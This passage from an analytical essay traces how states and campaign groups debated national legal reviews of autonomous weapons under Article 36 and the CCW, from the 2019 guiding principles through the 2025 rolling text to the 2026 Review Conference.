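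More complex weapons cost more to test, and countries that buy weapons off the shelf may be unable to afford the tests. Boulanin suggested letting manufacturers run tests under agreed conditions, as the United States does with a military adviser present, and making more use of computer simulation. He also favoured cooperation between states, but governments may not want to reveal sensitive technical details or become liable if another state relies on their tests.

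The lawyers also need help from engineers. Boulanin recommended technical training for military lawyers and some legal instruction for engineers, so that the engineers could take the law into account in their designs. The Belgian commission's six permanent members include a military doctor and an adviser on research and technology. Germany's reviewers must receive a full technical description of the weapon, covering its reliability and the risks that remain when forces use it as intended.

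*Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a report on a SIPRI conference, found that reviewers face similar difficulties with cyberwarfare, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement. A defence ministry that hired engineers to help review autonomous weapons could therefore probably use them to review these other technologies too.

### Proposals for better reviews

The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on review mechanisms to the first GGE session in 2017. It described the review process in depth and the challenges reviewers might face. In a 2019 statement to the GGE, the Netherlands said that more states should conduct reviews, that meaningful human control should play an important part in them, and that governments should be more open about the outcomes as well as the procedures. It thought the existing legal framework was sufficient for this.

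The campaign group Article 36 agreed that reviewers should examine human control, but did not accept that they could do so effectively under existing law. In *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* (2017), the group argued that states needed a specific legal obligation to ensure human control, which national reviewers would then apply. This was more constructive than treating reviews and a treaty as alternatives. The Dutch could consider human control in their own reviews straight away, whereas the group's proposal depended on negotiations that had not started. But without an agreed rule, another country's reviewers could ignore human control.

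Argentina concentrated on countries that import their weapons. In a 2018 working paper, it distinguished reviews by whether a state was studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon. Importers mostly review acquisitions, and Argentina thought such reviews lacked the technological and scientific elements needed for a robust result. It wanted a more universal standard, starting with a compendium of good practices for states that buy weapons. A country that buys the invented drone, for example, may receive the figure of 1% without learning which objects the manufacturer tested the drone on.

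Argentina's *Questionnaire on the Legal Review Mechanisms of New Weapons* (2019) then invited all states to describe their procedures. It asked whether a review is binding, whether reviewers consider human rights law and the Martens clause, and which kinds of expert take part. It also asked states that buy weapons whether they take account of another country's review, test the weapon themselves, or have ever rejected a weapon. India had asked a similar question about rejections in 2016. Argentina pointed out that the parties to Additional Protocol I had already agreed, in Article 84, to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol. This gave Argentina a legal basis for asking about procedures, but not for demanding the results of individual reviews.

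Argentina presented its initiative as a complement to a political declaration or a binding treaty. In the 2018 debate, Argentina called a declaration a "short-term option" and proposed a list of best practices alongside it, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. Switzerland wanted a declaration that would reaffirm the duty to review new weapons and commit states to retaining a necessary level of human control. Both countries were trying to improve reviews without ruling out stronger measures.

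Australia submitted a paper describing its own review process in August 2018. The Netherlands later praised the paper as "very transparent". Other governments can copy the procedure in such an account, and outsiders can see who is responsible for what, but the account cannot show how strictly reviewers apply the procedure.

By then much of the discussion had shifted from the review itself to the people who control a weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists papers from Britain, France and the United States that August on human control or on how people and machines work together. The British paper, *Human Machine Touchpoints*, covered human control over both the development of weapons and the targeting cycle, in which forces choose and attack targets. Britain still took this approach in 2023, when it described accountability measures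 from the first concept through the legal assessment to the decision to deploy a weapon under rules of engagement.

Looking at the whole life of a weapon is sensible, because designers, testers, lawyers and commanders each know something the others do not. The disagreement was over how much control at one stage can make up for a lack of it at another. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 2*, Australia seemed to regard control as sufficient if people had designed, tested and deployed a weapon and it operated within set rules of engagement and targeting directives. The campaign group Article 36 responded to a later British paper in its *Letter to the UK government*, worrying that the British idea of control might give too much weight to early research and development. The example of the invented drone supports that concern. Its designers can reduce the rate of false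 alarms and its reviewers can limit where it may fly, but only someone with current information about the area can tell whether it contains 100 civilian objects or 10,000.

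## The 2019 guiding principle on reviews and its later course

While delegates argued over how much a review could establish, the GGE also drafted principles that every government could accept. The GGE's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the first set of ten under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles". The group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". They deal with matters such as human responsibility, protection against hacking and the risk that terrorists might acquire the weapons, and principle (d) concerns legal reviews.

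According to SIPRI, the ten principles guided the GGE's discussions in 2019. Delegates added an eleventh that year, on how people and machines interact, as principle (c). The principle on reviews therefore became (e), but its wording did not change. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The principles are not binding.

### What the drafters changed

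Principle (e) follows Article 36 closely, but the differences affect whom it covers and what it requires.

| | Article 36 | Principle (e) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The Protocol itself | "In accordance with States' obligations under international law" |
| Who decides | "a High Contracting Party is under an obligation to determine" | "determination must be made" |
| What and when | A new weapon, means or method of warfare, from study to adoption | The same |
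| Which law | The Protocol and any other rule that applies to that party | "international law" |

In the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, Rain Liivoja explains the opening words as a concession to states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States. These words make the principle partly circular, because a state must review new weapons to the extent that it already has to. A government that recognises no such duty can accept the principle without taking one on, even though "must" sounds as if it applied to every CCW party.

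The phrase "determination must be made" leaves out who has to make it. This looks like the drafters' general style and not a concession on reviews, since the principles on human responsibility and accountability have the same construction. Read literally, the phrase would let a state that buys a weapon rely on the seller's review, which the ICRC's 2006 guide does not allow, but that probably reads too much into the wording.

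The omission of autonomous weapons from principle (e) seems more deliberate, since the next principle, on security and proliferation, mentions them. Liivoja attributes the omission partly to convenience and partly to anxiety about acknowledging that such weapons exist or making their use seem legitimate. Governments that wanted a ban had little reason to endorse a principle on how to approve these weapons.

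The principle does not help reviewers with the difficulties particular to autonomous weapons, such as unpredictable software or learning after approval. It also does not specify when an old weapon with new software becomes a new weapon. The GGE partly answered this question elsewhere in its 2018 report, where it noted that a modification that significantly changes a weapon's use "must be reviewed as applicable", but delegates did not include this in the principles.

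### What else the GGE agreed in 2019

The GGE's 2019 report also has a paragraph on national reviews, which Liivoja quotes. In it, delegates agreed that reviews are "a useful tool" for assessing whether international law would prohibit an autonomous weapon. They left each state free to choose its own method and made the exchange of best practices voluntary. They could agree to this without settling whether reviews were sufficient. The UK had claimed more for reviews in 2015, when it presented them as a reason not to make new law.

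The *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), which gives the chair's own view of the talks, lists the points that delegates could not settle. Many delegations valued reviews as a way to seek compliance with IHL. Some warned that weapons capable of learning could pose new problems for reviewers, and some wanted states to conduct reviews more openly. In 2015, the ICRC had asked governments to share actual reviews, and four years later delegations still had no consensus on transparency beyond voluntary exchange.

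The chair also recorded what governments wanted to do next:

- Some wanted a binding treaty, either as a CCW protocol or on its own, and some of them wanted a moratorium in the meantime.
- Some preferred a political declaration, which could lead to a non-binding code of conduct.
- Some called for better implementation of reviews, together with shared best practices or an annual review mechanism through the CCW.
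- A new proposal was for a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, like the Montreux Document of 2008 on private military companies.
- Some thought IHL was sufficient and that no further legal measures were necessary.

The chair noted that the options were not mutually exclusive, which is true of the first four. A government could support better reviews as a step towards a treaty or as a substitute for one. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), one speaker in the March 2019 debate called reviews necessary but not enough, because commanders would find it harder to understand the systems and to judge whether a particular use was lawful. The speaker also thought additional processes could improve reviews.

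### Three readings of principle (e)

Richard Moyes gave the most dismissive reading of principle (e) in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019). He wrote that it "does not add anything of value", since it restates an existing treaty obligation. He also thought that its opening words tied the duty to the treaty, and so avoided suggesting that all of Article 36 of the treaty is customary law.

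Moyes saw more promise in principle (g), under which risk assessments and mitigation measures "should be part of" the development of any weapon. This principle does not open with a clause about existing obligations, so a state outside the Protocol cannot cite such a clause to exempt itself. Moyes assumed that a risk assessment would include asking whether the weapon was unlawful. He thought it could also cover the harm that a type of weapon causes over many attacks, which a legal review may miss. This reading is hopeful, because principle (g) does not mention law and uses only the word "should".

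Moyes also pointed out that the GGE had adopted the principles to guide its further work, not as the result of that work. France and Germany had meanwhile presented all eleven as a political declaration through a group of states called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Moyes thought this let them say they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the text was unchanged.

The United States treated the principles as a foundation. In its *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), it said that principle (e) reaffirmed the principle in Article 36, which it still did not regard as customary international law. It then proposed seven good practices for reviewing autonomous weapons, reviving its earlier idea of a best-practices document in more detail.

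Several of the practices respond to problems that reviewers had raised. Lawyers should advise developers throughout development, including on ways to reduce harm to civilians. They should review the weapon again when engineers modify it or when forces plan to use it in a significantly different way. Realistic tests should show them the weapon's likely effects in different operational settings. A reviewer who followed these practices for the invented drone in the previous section would want test results from towns as well as open country.

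Another suggestion was that reviewers compare a weapon that has new autonomous functions with existing weapons that are not inherently indiscriminate. This is a reasonable way to start, but each approval could make the next one easier, as the campaign group Article 36 had feared. The last of the seven practices was for states to share good practices or "legal reviews of particular weapons where appropriate", subject to secrecy and commercial restrictions. Sharing actual reviews would be a real change, but with these qualifications each government would still decide whether to share its own.

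The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots rejected this approach in September 2020, in a statement available from Human Rights Watch. It said that compilations of existing law, promises of transparency and compendiums of best practice in reviews were premature and "not the answer". It thought the week's debate had shown that governments still doubted whether existing law was sufficient. It wanted a treaty, negotiated in another forum if the CCW could not start negotiations by its 2021 Review Conference.

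Moyes was right that principle (e) created no new legal duty. Its value was mostly diplomatic, because states outside the Protocol had joined its parties in affirming that new weapons must be checked. This gave later drafters an agreed sentence to work from, but it did not bring the two sides closer to agreeing on a treaty.

### Reviews inside the proposals for new rules

By 2022 governments on both sides had included reviews or good practice in their proposals, as a comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute shows (Anand and Puscas 2023, *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). In March 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US proposed non-binding principles and good practices. Each state would apply these through its own national system and could share its experience if it wished.

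The UK also proposed its own document of guidelines and best practices on applying IHL at each stage of a weapon's life. Although the document would not have been a treaty, the proposal was a considerable change from 2015, when the UK had not been convinced that even guidelines would be useful.

In July 2022 Argentina, the Philippines and six other states submitted a draft Protocol VI to the CCW. One of its seven articles was on weapons reviews. The draft also provided for an annual conference and required each party to report every year on its compliance, with the reports shared among all parties. Unlike Article 36, these provisions would have given other governments a regular occasion to ask about weapons reviews, though they would not necessarily have revealed the results.

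The draft protocol supports Liivoja's 2024 argument that states never had to choose between reviews and new law, because any treaty on autonomous weapons that a state joined would become part of the law its reviewers apply. Liivoja acknowledged why critics had been suspicious, since the governments most vocal about reviews had at first firmly opposed binding rules.

Liivoja also argued that autonomous weapons need reviews more than simpler weapons do. A procurement official with basic legal advice can probably recognise a banned anti-personnel mine, because the device is simple and the treaty defines it concisely. But if states agreed on a required level of human control, or prohibited unpredictable systems, somebody would have to examine each weapon closely to see whether it complied. He expected new rules to have "negligible" effects without effective national reviews.

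The argument that rules need reviewers to apply them is convincing for rules about control and predictability. It is weaker for a simple ban, for example on autonomous weapons designed to attack people, because a government could often tell from the specification that it should not buy one. Reviewers also need a rule on human control, because without one each country's lawyers will go on deciding for themselves how much control is enough.

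### The 2023 report

The GGE turned to the content of reviews in its 2023 report. In a paragraph that Liivoja quotes, the group concluded that reviews of autonomous weapons "must seek to assess whether they are capable of being used in conformity" with international law. The group said reviewers should consider the weapon's technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of target. Liivoja points out that the paragraph applies specifically to autonomous weapons and deals with the quality of the review, whatever its legal basis.

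The phrase "capable of being used" is close to the American test, and so is narrower than Article 36. The instruction to consider intended use and types of target partly offsets this, because a reviewer can hardly examine either without asking where the weapon will operate.

The words "seek to" were also controversial. They appear in the draft of the GGE's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), and the Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka's *statement on Legal Review* (2023) of 17 May supported Swiss and Irish suggestions to delete them. Deleting them would require a reviewer to reach an answer rather than only try to, which might mean rejecting a weapon too opaque to assess. Liivoja's quotation still includes the words.

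Sri Lanka also wanted reviewers to consider unintended harm from malfunctions, cyber-attacks or programming errors. This suggestion was useful because, if a mere malfunction does not violate the law of war, as the United States held, the review is one of the few times a lawyer can ask how likely a malfunction is.

Governments settled the report in private, after Russia had asked for civil society and the ICRC to leave the room. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* called the result "fundamentally lacking in meaning". According to Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, the main conclusion was that forces must not use these weapons if they cannot be used in compliance with IHL. That seems to add little to existing law. The paragraph on reviews is more informative.

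Outside the GGE, Australia and the UK convened expert meetings on how states review weapons, particularly autonomous ones. Liivoja suggested that better reviews, and more states conducting them, might be the first tangible outcome of the GGE's work. He cautioned that some of the countries that improved their procedures might have done so without the GGE's work.

### From "must" to "should"

In 2024 the GGE began work on a rolling text, the chair's evolving draft of elements for a possible instrument. *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, again uses most of the wording of Article 36 in its clause on reviews. This time the clause refers to autonomous weapons by name and makes clear that states are to conduct the review. But its verb is now "should", and it appears in a list of measures for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations".

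The new wording changes little for parties to Additional Protocol I, which still have a treaty duty to conduct reviews. For other states, reviews become a recommendation. The wording reads as weaker than principle (e), but it also reflects the legal position more openly, since the "must" of 2019 depended on a state's existing obligations. Sharing practice is still voluntary, with the usual exceptions for national security and commercial secrets.

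Since 2018, "must" has also become "should" in the clause on modifications, but more kinds of change now call for a review. In 2018 the test was whether a modification significantly changed a weapon's use. Under the rolling text, it is enough that the modification significantly changes the weapon's expected effects or how it identifies, selects or engages targets. A software update that altered how the invented drone recognises vehicles would probably count, even if the army went on using the drone as before. The state would still decide for itself what is significant.

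Other parts of the draft may matter more to reviewers than the clause on reviews, because they contain standards that a lawyer could apply. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", including by limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

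These are largely the factors that the campaign group Article 36 had listed in 2015. The draft sets no figures for them, but reviewers in different countries would at least ask the same questions. All of this was provisional, because the GGE treated nothing as agreed until it had agreed on everything.

### Before the Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". In March 2026 its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told reporters that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument would realistically be missed (Al-Monitor, 2026). According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, Belgium warned other delegations before the final session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

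In den Bosch told the Preparatory Committee for the Seventh Review Conference that the GGE had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The report included a set of elements, but the group had still not decided whether they were meant for a treaty.

Many governments wanted to go further. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them CCW parties. The ICRC had not called for a ban in the early years of the talks, but its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* now described the Review Conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

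If the CCW parties, who decide by consensus, adopt a binding protocol with a firm duty to conduct reviews and the United States joins it, the country could have a treaty obligation to review autonomous weapons for the first time. Under a political declaration, American reviews would remain a matter of policy.
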